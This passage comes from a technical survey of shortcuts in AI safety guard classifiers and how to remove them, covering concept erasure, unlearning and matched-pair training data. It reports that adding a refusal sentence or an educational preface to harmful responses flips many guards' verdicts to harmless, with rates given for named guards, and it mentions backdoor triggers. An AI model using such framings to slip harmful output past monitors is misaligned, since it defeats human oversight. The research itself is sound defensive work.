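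An eraser can't take a prompt's harmfulness as an input, since that is what the guard has to decide. But we can train it on data in which the word and harm are uncorrelated, such as matched pairs. Making the verdict independent of the word across all prompts in such data no longer conflicts with accuracy.

### How much information can survive

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the general form of this trade-off. If the erased representation *Z* is independent of the property *A*, the information it can keep about the original representation *X* has an upper limit:

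I(*Z*; *X*) ≤ H(*X* | *A*)

The conditional autoencoder is designed to reach the same limit, which is the uncertainty left about *X* once *A* is known. But the inequality holds even if the property is related to other information worth keeping.

In the 80% example, suppose the representation records only whether the keyword is present and whether the prompt is harmful. The keyword takes 1 bit. Given the keyword, harm adds 0.72 bits, the uncertainty of an 80/20 split. The representation therefore holds 1.72 bits, and perfect erasure of the keyword can leave at most 0.72 of them. Recording harm in full takes 1 bit, so erasure must also remove some information about harm.

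One representation that reaches the 70% limit sorts the prompts into three groups. The first 20% are all harmful, another 20% are all harmless, and the remaining 60% are harmful exactly when they contain the keyword. Without knowing whether the keyword is present, a guard can only guess on the last group, so it is right on 40% of prompts plus half of the other 60%, or 70% in total. This representation holds only 0.4 bits of information about harm. The 0.72-bit limit covers information of any kind, so reaching it would not guarantee the best possible guard.

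The paper also shows that a representation keeping *u* bits in total must retain at least *u* − H(*X* | *A*) bits about the property, or zero if that is negative. In the example, keeping a full bit means retaining at least 0.28 bits about the keyword. The proofs assume a finite set of possible representations, each belonging to only one group. That is a reasonable simplification for keywords, since a text either contains "kill" or doesn't.

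No eraser can do better than these limits, and on some data it may be impossible to reach them. In controlled tests, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* found that existing methods either revealed a lot about the property or lost all the useful information.

### Erasing negation words from a text classifier

The closest precedent for erasing keyword shortcuts from a safety classifier is *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). Kumar, Tan and Sharma tried to remove a lexical shortcut from a classifier trained on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier decided whether the second sentence contradicted the first. Words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are more common in contradictions, so a classifier can use them as a shortcut.

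The tested erasure methods rely on a probe to locate the cue, but that probe may also use features of the task. This can happen even when the cue's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, because training favours classifiers that leave a wide margin between the two groups.

For example, let the horizontal coordinate measure how strongly "kill" registers in a text and the vertical coordinate measure harm, with zero neutral on both.

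| Text | Original position | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with "kill" | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless, without "kill" | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Harmless, with "kill" | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Harmful, without "kill" | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe that uses only the horizontal coordinate identifies the word every time, but the first two texts are only 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that adds the two coordinates also does so, and every text is about 1.41 units from its boundary. Training to maximise the margin therefore produces the second probe, which uses harm to predict the word.

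INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1), which makes the first two texts identical, although one is harmful and the other harmless. The last two texts still differ in the word, so a second round would delete the only remaining direction. The first round has therefore lost information about harm without removing the word cue, even though the original coordinates separated harm from the cue perfectly.

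Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that didn't use the cue, so erasing it should not have changed them. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the cue, so the cue could not help predict the label. They then ran INLP using data in which the cue and the label matched in 50% to 99% of cases. (In the earlier calculation, the keyword and harm match in 80% of cases.)

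Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the MultiNLI classifier to random guessing at every tested level of correlation above 50%. On two tweet tasks, erasing the author's gender or race reduced accuracy to below 60%. On a synthetic task of detecting number words, with sentence length as the cue, the damage came faster when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping early did not reliably help. On the synthetic task with an 80% match, accuracy began to fall at about the seventh round. By then, INLP had made the classifier depend on a cue it had previously ignored, and changing that cue shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

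Twenty rounds is a harsh test, and the classifiers stayed frozen. LEACE, published a year later, needs no probe and deletes only one direction for a yes-or-no property, so it can't erase a whole representation this way. It still removes some of the information about harm if texts containing "kill" are harmful more often than other texts.

Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words on MultiNLI but left a substantial amount, and it made no significant difference on the tweet tasks. Because the task's own features predict the cue, a probe can be equally accurate on a network that still uses the cue and one that doesn't. The network that still uses it may also have a wider margin on the main task.

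The results also make a drop in recall after keyword erasure harder to interpret. The guard may have used the word, or the eraser may have also removed some information about harm. Kumar and colleagues showed that recall can drop the same way in a classifier that never used the cue.

They proposed a more direct measure of reliance on the cue, based on the examples that go against the correlation. For a guard, these are harmless prompts with the keyword and harmful prompts without it. The spuriousness score is

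|1 − accuracy of the tested classifier / accuracy of a clean classifier|

with both accuracies measured on those examples. If a clean guard gets 90% of them right and the tested guard gets 72%, the score is 0.2. On the synthetic task, where the researchers could edit the cue in the text, the score correlated strongly (0.83) with how much such edits changed the predictions. It does depend on having a good clean classifier, which may itself use other shortcuts.

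### Preserving the covariance with harm

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) also argued that erasers tend to remove useful features along with the cue. Their method estimates the cue and the useful features together, but it doesn't guarantee linear guardedness. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduced SPLINCE, which keeps that guarantee and also preserves information relevant to the task.

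Like LEACE, SPLINCE looks for the matrix *P* that moves the representations least while making their covariance with the erased property zero. It adds a second condition:

*P* Cov(*X*, word) = 0 and *P* Cov(*X*, harm) = Cov(*X*, harm)

The second condition leaves the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless texts unchanged. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* notes that preserving only the size of this difference would be a weaker requirement. The difference could then turn in a direction that a frozen guard does not use.

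The table shows both methods applied to the 80% example. The first coordinate is 0.5 for texts with the keyword and −0.5 for the rest, and the second is 0.5 for harmful texts and −0.5 for harmless ones.

| Text | Share of texts | Original | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with keyword | 40% | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) | (0.19, 0.31) |
| Harmful, without keyword | 10% | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.8) | (0.75, 1.25) |
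| Harmless, with keyword | 10% | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.8) | (−0.75, −1.25) |
| Harmless, without keyword | 40% | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.2) | (−0.19, −0.31) |

Suppose a frozen guard flags texts whose second coordinate is above 0.25. After LEACE, it misses the most common kind of harmful text, which scores only 0.2, but after SPLINCE it catches every harmful text. A frozen guard that used only the keyword coordinate would change even more, because LEACE sets that coordinate to zero for every text, while SPLINCE makes it positive exactly when a text is harmful. Real representations encode harm noisily, so such a guard would improve much less in practice.

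Both methods avoid the 70% limit here because they equalise only averages. A threshold at zero on the second coordinate still separates harmful from harmless texts perfectly, and it flags 80% of texts with the keyword and 20% of the rest.

SPLINCE's advantage disappears if the guard's last layer is a linear classifier that developers refit after the erasure. Holstege and colleagues prove that all linear erasers that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions after refitting, as long as the refitting uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). In the table, the second coordinate after SPLINCE is the second coordinate after LEACE multiplied by about 1.56, so a new classifier can undo the difference by changing its weights.

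The choice of method does matter when the refitting includes regularisation or when the last layer stays frozen. The experiments cover both situations, mostly with last-layer representations. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did better than the earlier methods LEACE and SAL on Bias in Bios and on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes, reducing bias with little loss of performance on the main task. SAL is equivalent to Mean Projection when the property has two values.

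For guards, SPLINCE is probably most promising when the verdict layer is frozen. But it preserves covariance with the harm label, whatever its source. If harmful training prompts are usually commands and harmless ones are usually questions, it preserves that shortcut too. And if the word and harm covary with the representation in the same direction, no matrix can remove the first covariance while preserving the second.

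### Filtering out a topic before classification

CURE, from Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, deals with conceptual shortcuts, where a classifier reacts to a topic instead of a particular word. For example, a classifier of restaurant reviews may learn that reviews about food are positive. CURE leaves the language model frozen and adds small networks on top of it, in three stages:

1. Train a content extractor to change the representation so that a concept classifier assigns every topic the same probability. A second network tries to rebuild the original representation from the extractor's output, which discourages the extractor from deleting everything else.
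2. Train a debiasing module to bring the original representation and the extracted one close together. A setting called the margin controls how much of the topic may remain.
3. Train the debiasing module together with the sentiment classifier.

Kocak and colleagues trained models on film and business reviews about topics strongly associated with one sentiment, then tested them on reviews about topics with little or no such association. RoBERTa's accuracy on these new topics rose from 78.8% to 83.5% for films and from 89.3% to 91.5% for businesses. Accuracy on familiar topics rose about one point. DistilBERT and MPNet, two other language models, gained about two points on the new topics.

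Removing the second network from the first stage cut RoBERTa's accuracy on business reviews from 91.5% to 79.8%, but cut DistilBERT's by only half a percentage point. Kocak and colleagues suggest that the extractor had learned to give many different texts similar representations, which hides the topic but also discards useful information.

The test reviews are about topics other than food, so the results don't directly show that the classifier has stopped treating food as a positive sign. In the equivalent test for a guard, it would be trained on prompts with "kill" and then tested on prompts with neutral words. A better test of keyword reliance would use harmless prompts with "kill" and harmful prompts without it.

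Kocak and colleagues also take the extractor's smooth training as evidence that topic and content are not completely entangled. This supports only a modest conclusion, because training can reach a compromise between two conflicting goals. The main results report accuracy and F1, so they don't show whether a newly trained probe could still detect the topic, as such probes did with gender in the R-LACE study.

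CURE adds only about 2% to RoBERTa's parameters and barely changes the time needed to classify a text. But someone has to identify the topics first, which the researchers did with GPT-4o.

### When two features share a direction

A network may represent a word and harm in overlapping directions even if the two are uncorrelated in the data. Networks often have to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied this in an autoencoder with 16 input features and four hidden dimensions. Each feature appeared independently in 10% of inputs.

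The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 0 when they are at right angles, 1 when they are the same and −1 when they are opposite. If the cosine is *ρ*, deleting one direction leaves the other with 1 − *ρ*² of its squared length. With a cosine of 0.9, an angle of about 26°, that is 1 − 0.81, or 19%.

For example, let the word's direction be (1, 0) and harm's direction be (0.9, 0.44). Deleting the horizontal coordinate removes the word but also shrinks harm's direction to (0, 0.44), so a frozen guard would receive a much weaker harm signal.

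An oblique projection, which deletes one direction by sliding points along a slant, can keep harm intact. It has to send (1, 0) to zero and leave (0.9, 0.44) unchanged. It must therefore send (0, 0.44) to (0.9, 0.44), which stretches that vector from a length of 0.44 to 1. This is a 2.3-fold increase, and Samanta and colleagues prove that no matrix can do the job with less. The general minimum is

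1 / √(1 − *ρ*²)

At a cosine of 0.99, the stretch factor is already about 7.1. The matrix also amplifies noise in the stretched direction, so a small error in the representation could push a borderline prompt over the guard's threshold.

When the cosine between the two features is 1 or −1, they lie on the same line, so any matrix that removes one also removes the other.

Samanta and colleagues show the damage in 30 models where features A and B pointed in opposite directions. LEACE made B undetectable but raised the average error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044. Training only the output layer to stop outputting B left the error for A unchanged. This suggests that, at least when the overlap is severe, it is better to change how a guard uses its representation to reach a verdict than to edit the representation itself.

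It is unknown how often the overlap is this severe in guards. When the autoencoders learned their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs with independent features, and in 116 of 240 runs where the data never contained A and B together. A keyword and harm often occur together, so their directions may tend to be arranged differently. The experiments covered only cosines from 0 to −1, although the formulas give the same values for positive cosines.

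### Silenced features that come back

The error for A was unchanged, but B's information was still there. In a larger set of 100 models with A and B in opposite directions, Samanta and colleagues measured how well B's output detected B, using AUROC (another name for AUC). After training to silence B, the AUROC was 0.505, almost exactly chance. Restoring a single number, B's bias, raised it to 0.815.

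The output layer computes a score, adds the bias and replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose the score is 0.8 for inputs with B and 0.3 for inputs without it. With a bias of −1, both outputs are zero, so B looks absent. With a bias of −0.2, the outputs are 0.6 and 0.1, so the difference is visible again.

At a threshold with about 1% false positives, the restored output detected 35.5% of inputs with B, so the recovery was real but incomplete. Taking the absolute value of the silenced score instead also made the output larger, but lowered AUROC to 0.159 because the output tended to be higher for inputs without B. A larger output alone is therefore poor evidence that a feature has returned.

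Restoring the bias stopped working when the earlier layer, the encoder, could also change during the silencing. With the encoder learning as fast as the output layer, AUROC after the repair was 0.501. A linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but a more flexible probe based on decision trees still reached 0.722, so some information about B remained even after the encoder changed.

Most of the weakening came from training the other outputs. B was independent of them, so any trace of B in the shared dimensions only added errors to their predictions, and training reduced that trace. When the researchers kept B out of the inputs during this training, its representation did not shrink.

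This suggests that further training could weaken a keyword's representation in a guard if the word no longer helps predict harm. If the word still correlates with harm, the same training would reward the guard for keeping that representation. Samanta and colleagues give a similar caveat about correlated features. Their model is also far too small and artificial to show what happens in a language model.

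Further training can also reverse an erasure. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise several logical clauses, each a combination of inputs that all have to be true. They then made the networks forget one clause in three ways:

- Gradient ascent trains the network to get the clause wrong.
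- The task vector method finds the weight changes that strengthen the clause, then applies them in reverse.
- Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only data without the clause.

After applying each method, they trained the network for up to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and checked whether it could again detect the forgotten clause at least 80% of the time. The table shows the share of networks that recovered.

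| Forgetting method | Training on the forgotten clause | Training on all clauses | Training only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Task vector | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Distillation | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the task vector method, recovery from unrelated clauses took a median of only 14 epochs. Kodama and colleagues found that gradient ascent and the task vector method had barely changed the weights that encoded the clause. Further training then moved those weights almost directly back towards their original values. Distillation had produced a different set of weights that did not contain the old encoding.

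These methods edit the network's weights, whereas LEACE and SPLINCE add a fixed step that edits its representations, so the recovery rates don't directly apply to them. But developers regularly update guards to cover new kinds of harm. An update could restore a shortcut even if none of the new training examples contain the keyword, so it would be sensible to repeat the keyword tests after each update.

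## Suppressing refusal phrases in guard models

Researchers have suppressed one phrase shortcut in guards already in use. When a guard judges a chatbot's response, a sentence declining the request can lead the guard to label the response harmless even though harmful instructions follow. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues measured this shortcut in nine guards and weakened it in seven of them without retraining.

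### Where the shortcut comes from

Feng and colleagues counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in two training sets. One is WildGuardMix, which Rao and colleagues built for WildGuard. The other is GR-Train, the training set for a family of guards that Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GuardReasoner*. These guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
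|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A guard that labeled every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would correctly classify 89% of these WildGuardMix responses and 93% of those in GR-Train.

The labels are reasonable, since a real refusal is harmless, but the data lacks responses that decline and then help anyway. Rao and colleagues instructed language models either to refuse or to comply with each prompt, never to do both. They also had GPT-4 write harder cases, such as helpful answers with caveats and warnings, but mostly for harmless prompts.

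In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built a more varied training set, Aegis2. They added 5,200 safe responses to harmful prompts, in which a model refuses outright, offers other help, explains the possible consequences or changes the subject. A guard can't find all of these by looking for refusal phrases. But refusals in Aegis2 are still labelled safe, so a refusal phrase may predict the safe label as reliably as it does in WildGuardMix. Feng and colleagues did not count the label combinations in Aegis2, which would help show whether it does.

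### Adding a refusal to a harmful response

The main test used 282 harmful responses from WildGuard's test set and 394 from Aegis2's. Feng and colleagues added one sentence at the start, middle or end of each response. The added sentence was either one of three refusal phrases, based on the most common refusals in WildGuardMix, or one of three controls: an offer of the requested information, a remark about safety or an irrelevant fact.

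Their failure rate is the share of all harmful responses for which at least one of the three phrases changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. These are the results on WildGuard's test set with the sentence at the start:

| Guard | Training data | Failures with refusal phrases | Failures with control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
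| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard's 37.7% flip rate understates the effect of refusal phrases because it counts all harmful responses, including those the model missed without the phrases. WildGuard caught only 67% of the unaltered harmful responses, so the phrases flipped more than half of its correct verdicts. On the Aegis2 test set, a refusal at the end of the response flipped 70% of its correct verdicts.

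The guards trained on Aegis2 reacted to refusals about as little as to the control sentences. This is consistent with unvaried training data creating the shortcut, but the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, so the data can't be the only factor. Training one model on WildGuardMix and a copy of it on Aegis2 would be a cleaner test.

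General chat models have a similar bias even without being trained as guards. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 of them to compare a text with a copy that began with an apologetic refusal. Nine favoured the copy as safer. A guard built from such a model may inherit part of the shortcut.

In a separate test in September 2026, *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues) added a short refusal to 300 harmful responses and found large differences between newer guards. The refusal flipped 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts but only 0.3% of those from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard that reasons from a written policy. A preface claiming an educational purpose flipped more of Llama Guard 4's verdicts (12.3%), so removing its refusal shortcut would still leave it open to other framings.

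Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, with two grading prompts. The first included a warning that a refusal followed by harmful detail is unsafe, but the added refusal still flipped 19.9% of correct verdicts. The second, which instructed the model to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content, cut this to 1.7%. For judges that follow instructions well, rewriting the prompt may be a simpler fix than editing the network.

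### A familiar phrase or the idea of refusing

WildGuard's shortcut depends on more than a single word. When Feng and colleagues inserted only the part of a refusal phrase that mentions the request, no verdicts flipped. A bare statement of inability flipped 4.6% of verdicts, the full sentence 21.4%, and the full sentence with an apology 37.7%. They conclude that WildGuard responds to the intent to refuse, which makes this shortcut different from the keyword bias that Tasawong and colleagues found in prompt guards.

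Similarity to the training data could also explain much of the pattern. The researchers took the phrases from common refusals in WildGuard's training data, so a more complete phrase also matches that data more closely. Two other wordings that were equally complete as refusals flipped only 15.0% and 7.1% of verdicts. On GuardReasoner-1B, however, those two wordings flipped slightly more verdicts than any of the original three, so the guards don't all depend on the same phrases.

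When an added phrase flipped WildGuard's harm label, the guard newly classified the response as a refusal in only 62% of cases. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the figure was only 19%. The shortcut therefore seems partly separate from the guards' ability to recognise refusals, which makes it plausible to suppress the shortcut and keep that ability.

### Splitting a guard into two branches

Each layer of a guard model contains attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and MLP neurons, which process each token's representation separately. Both add their outputs to that representation. Feng and colleagues used sparse complementary masking to look for a small set of heads and neurons responsible for the shortcut.

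The method is adapted from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used it to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger deliberately trained into a model. Switching off the components it found cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0.4%. In a refusal shortcut, a short piece of text also overrides the rest of the input, but the shortcut arises by accident and may be less localised.

For most of the guards, the method works as follows:

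1. Find 300 combinations of a harmful response and a refusal phrase in the WildGuardMix training data for which the phrase flips the guard's correct verdict. Add 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliances. (Qwen3Guard-8B was robust enough that only 248 examples were available in total.)
2. Give every head and neuron a gate that is either on (1) or off (0). The components with open gates form the retained branch. Reversing every gate gives the complementary branch, which contains all the other heads and neurons.
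3. Train the gates but not the guard's weights. The retained branch has to reproduce the guard's original outputs on the ordinary examples, while the complementary branch has to reproduce its wrong verdicts on the altered responses.
4. Switch off the complementary branch permanently by setting its components' weights to zero.

If *M* is the set of gates, training minimises

10 · L_correct(*M*) + L_shortcut(1 − *M*) + 10 · L_size

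The first two terms measure how far each branch's outputs are from their targets. The third penalises a large complementary branch, so that the method switches off few components.

A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient for training. Each gate therefore stores an adjustable number *t*, which the sigmoid function σ(*t*) converts to a value between 0 and 1. The network rounds this value to 0 or 1 when it computes a verdict, but training ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient.

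Suppose one head adds 2 to a guard's harm score when a response contains harmful instructions, and one neuron subtracts 3 when the response contains a refusal phrase. A harmful response with the phrase scores −1, so the guard allows it. If the head goes to the retained branch and the neuron to the complementary branch, switching off the neuron raises the score to 2 and the guard flags the response. But if the neuron also helped detect another kind of harm, the guard would become worse at detecting it. Components in real networks also affect one another, so their contributions don't simply add up.

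The retained branch learns only from ordinary examples, never from altered responses paired with the correct verdict, and the method relies on the complementary branch to capture the shortcut. For GuardReasoner, whose output includes written reasoning, Feng and colleagues trained the two branches on different altered versions of the same response. The retained branch learned from a version with a phrase that had left the guard's verdict correct, and the complementary branch from a version with a phrase that had made the verdict wrong.

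Training the gates took at most a few hours on one graphics processor, and the edited guard needs no extra computation for each verdict.

### Results in seven guards

Feng and colleagues left out the two Aegis2 guards, which had little to fix. The table shows the other seven on WildGuard's test set, before and after the edit, with the refusal phrases at the start. The last column, calculated from the published recall and F1, gives how many of the 1,406 harmless responses each guard flagged.

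| Guard | Components switched off | Failures | F1 for harm | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 8.6% | 37.7% → 2.9% | 75.9% → 76.3% | 29 → 47 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 2.7% | 21.7% → 11.7% | 78.4% → 76.1% | 42 → 70 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 4.3% | 16.0% → 8.5% | 79.3% → 80.6% | 42 → 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1.6% | 18.1% → 0.4% | 66.8% → 65.3% | 79 → 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.9% | 6.4% → 0.4% | 71.1% → 73.9% | 37 → 90 |
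| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 0.9% | 8.9% → 0.4% | 76.3% → 73.4% | 68 → 75 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.7% | 6.0% → 0.0% | 79.0% → 79.2% | 69 → 72 |
| Average | | 16.4% → 3.4% | 75.3% → 75.0% | 52 → 81 |

Average recall on unaltered responses also rose, from 71.6% to 76.7%. Subtracting the failures from recall gives the share of harmful responses that a guard flags both in their original form and with any of the three phrases added. On average, this share rose from 55% to 73%.

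Although F1 barely changed, the edited guards flagged more responses of every kind, and both Llama Guard models more than doubled their false alarms. A guard that is more inclined to label responses harmful is harder to flip with any added sentence, so some of their improvement may be unrelated to refusals. Refusal phrases fooled Llama Guard 3 8B less often after the edit (0.4%) than control sentences did before the edit (4.3%). Testing the edited guards with the control sentences would show how much of the change is specific to refusals, but the published results do not include this test.

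A general shift can't explain everything, though. GuardReasoner-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B flagged only two or three more harmless responses, yet their failures fell by 7.5 and 6.0 points. Comparing the edited guard with the original at a lower threshold would show how much the edit adds, as it would for the score correction that Tasawong and colleagues tested.

The edit worked at positions the researchers had not used to train the gates. Average failures fell from 7.7% to 2.3% for phrases in the middle of a response and from 12.2% to 2.8% for phrases at the end. It also worked on other datasets. With phrases at the start, failures fell from 20.4% to 4.1% on the Aegis2 test set and from 17.0% to 4.0% on BeaverTails, which supplied 1,733 harmful responses.

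GuardReasoner-1B had the weakest results. With phrases at the end of responses in WildGuard's test set, its failure rate rose from 5.3% to 5.7%. With phrases at the start of responses in the Aegis2 test set, the rate fell only from 30.1% to 14.2%, and recall on unaltered responses dropped from 82.2% to 77.7%. One possible reason is that the guard's verdict depends on reasoning it generates first, so the phrase has more ways to influence the result.

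In WildGuard, the successful version switched off 0.5% of the attention heads and 8.6% of the neurons. Switching off only heads left failures at 16.0%. Switching off only neurons reduced failures to zero, but recall on unaltered responses fell from 67.4% to 30.1%. That zero means little, because a phrase can't flip the verdict on a harmful response that the guard already misses. Feng and colleagues do not report a control that switches off the same number of randomly chosen components.

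### Recognising real refusals

Five of the seven guards also label refusals. Their average F1 on this task fell slightly, from 87.1% to 86.6%, while the share of real refusals they recognised fell from 98.9% to 96.9%. WildGuard's share fell the most, from 98.0% to 93.1%, but it became better at recognising compliance.

After editing, the guards were also less likely to misclassify a harmful answer as a refusal when a refusal phrase was added to it. The share of harmful responses misclassified this way fell from 25.3% to 7.7% on average, and from 51.5% to 2.9% for WildGuard. The edited guards still identify most real refusals correctly.

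This is good evidence that the guard no longer uses the phrase, since Feng and colleagues changed the phrase, kept the harmful content fixed and compared the verdicts. It doesn't show that the phrase was removed from the guard's representations, because they did not train a new probe to check whether it could still be read from them. A guard that recognises 97% of real refusals must also still carry plenty of information about refusing.

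The evidence that the edited guards stopped relying on refusal phrases is also limited, because the main test used the same three phrases that the researchers used to train the gates. They tried three more phrases, but only on the unedited guards. The edited guards were therefore tested on new responses, positions and datasets, but not on new refusal phrases. This matters most for GuardReasoner-1B, whose failure rate before the edit rose from 21.7% with three phrases to 28.1% with six.

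The edit might survive further training better than some of the forgetting methods that Kodama and colleagues tested. Feng and colleagues set all the weights into and out of each switched-off neuron to zero, so its gradient is also zero and ordinary training can't switch it back on. Other neurons could relearn the shortcut, and so could the switched-off heads, because only their output weights are set to zero.

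### Why refusals are easier to separate from harm

Research on chat models offers one reason the edit could leave recognition of harm intact. Zhao, Huang and colleagues showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that these models represent a request's harmfulness and the decision to refuse it along different directions. When they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction to the representation changed the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no.

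In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between the two directions, so by the formula in the previous section, deleting one would leave about 99% of the other's squared length. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found similarly small overlaps at every layer of a model built for Indian languages. But Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions largely coincide in the middle layers and separate only later, so an edit could do more damage in the middle layers than in later ones. All three studies concern a chat model's own decision to refuse, and a guard that judges whether another model refused may represent refusal differently.

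Refusal phrases are also convenient to work with because adding one to harmful instructions doesn't make them less harmful, so researchers can create as many matched examples as they like by inserting a sentence. By contrast, the word "bomb" is often part of what makes a request harmful, and replacing it can change the request. Wording and harm also overlap inside guards. When Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's representations of indirect harmful requests towards those of blunt ones, without changing the text, the share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%.

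## Training guards on matched pairs

The main alternative to erasure is to change the training data so that alarming words stop predicting the label. If every harmful prompt has a harmless twin with the same vocabulary, a guard gains little by counting keywords. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July report from the company Astroware AI, describes guards trained this way. They judge prompts only. (Aegis2's varied safe responses follow a similar principle for guards that judge answers.)

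The report traces the idea to earlier research on tasks such as sentiment classification, in which people edited a text just enough to reverse its label. Classifiers trained on only the original texts or only the edited ones failed on the other set, so a guard needs to be trained on both versions of each text.

### Writing a harmless twin

HaloGuard's developers started from a written policy that divides harmful and harmless requests into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the policy lists words that also occur in legitimate requests, and the legitimate requests most easily confused with harmful ones. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the legitimate requests include requests to analyse fire investigation reports or teach fire science.

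A language model then writes a harmful prompt and its twin together, copying the style of a real prompt. The twin keeps the topic and the alarming words but takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensics. Here is an invented pair:

- Harmful: "Which accelerant would make a warehouse fire hardest to put out?"
- Harmless: "Which accelerant did investigators find after the warehouse fire?"

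Suppose "accelerant" appears in 45 harmful training prompts and 5 harmless ones, the same imbalance as "kill" in the first example of a shortcut. Adding a harmless twin for each harmful prompt raises the harmless count to 50. Flagging every prompt that contains the word is then right 47% of the time instead of 90%, and the imbalance falls from 0.8 to about 0.05.

Pairs with similar wording but different intent mainly address false alarms. To catch harmful requests that avoid the alarming words, a guard also needs training on pairs with the same intent but different wording. HaloGuard's developers partly covered this by rewriting some harmful prompts as role play, stories or indirect requests.

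The final data came from a pool that contained 155,769 harmless twins. The released set has about 1.26 million prompts, including translations and reformatted copies. Of all these prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary requests.

If a twin labelled harmless contained dangerous instructions, the guard would learn to allow them, so the developers checked the content in several ways. The specification for each twin names four to six real laws, cases, agencies or similar references, and forbids practical detail about causing harm. The developers corrected errors that a search-based check found in about 3% of these references. A filter rejects or rewrites harmless prompts that come close to giving instructions, and another check compares each label with the text.

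The developers also kept both halves of each pair, with all their translations and variants, together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the guard could score well on a test prompt by recognising its topic from the other half of the pair, seen in training.

### Results without an ablation

HaloGuard comes in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller one averaged an F1 of 90.9% over seven test sets, compared with 87.0% for the best other open guard. It flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The table compares it with the best other guard on each set and shows where the developers had used training prompts from the same source.

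| Test set | HaloGuard 0.8B, F1 | Best other guard, F1 | Same source used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7% | 81.0% | not listed |
| Aegis | 86.7% | 91.4% | yes |
| Aegis2 | 87.9% | 86.8% | yes |
| ToxicChat | 83.5% | 75.6% | yes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0% | 100.0% | not listed |
| HarmBench | 98.7% | 100.0% | not listed |
| WildGuard | 95.9% | 88.9% | yes |

The report attributes the large gains on ToxicChat and WildGuard to the guard's handling of keyword shortcuts. But HaloGuard's developers modeled their own data on training prompts from both sources, so familiarity with similar prompts could explain part of the gains. The smaller gain on OpenAI Moderation is cleaner evidence that the guard improved.

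These results don't isolate the effect of the twins, because HaloGuard also differs from competing guards in its underlying model, its policy, and the amount and variety of its data. A direct test would train the same model with the twins replaced by an equal number of unrelated harmless prompts, but *HaloGuard 1.0* reports no such comparison. It also gives no results on XSTest, and such results would be hard to interpret because the training sources include about 21,000 prompts derived from XSTest.

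The false alarms that remain are mostly real mistakes. When the developers reviewed 1,420 apparent errors against their own policy, they blamed wrong test labels for 77% of the missed harmful prompts, but for only 3% of the false alarms.

### Shortcuts that the twins bring in

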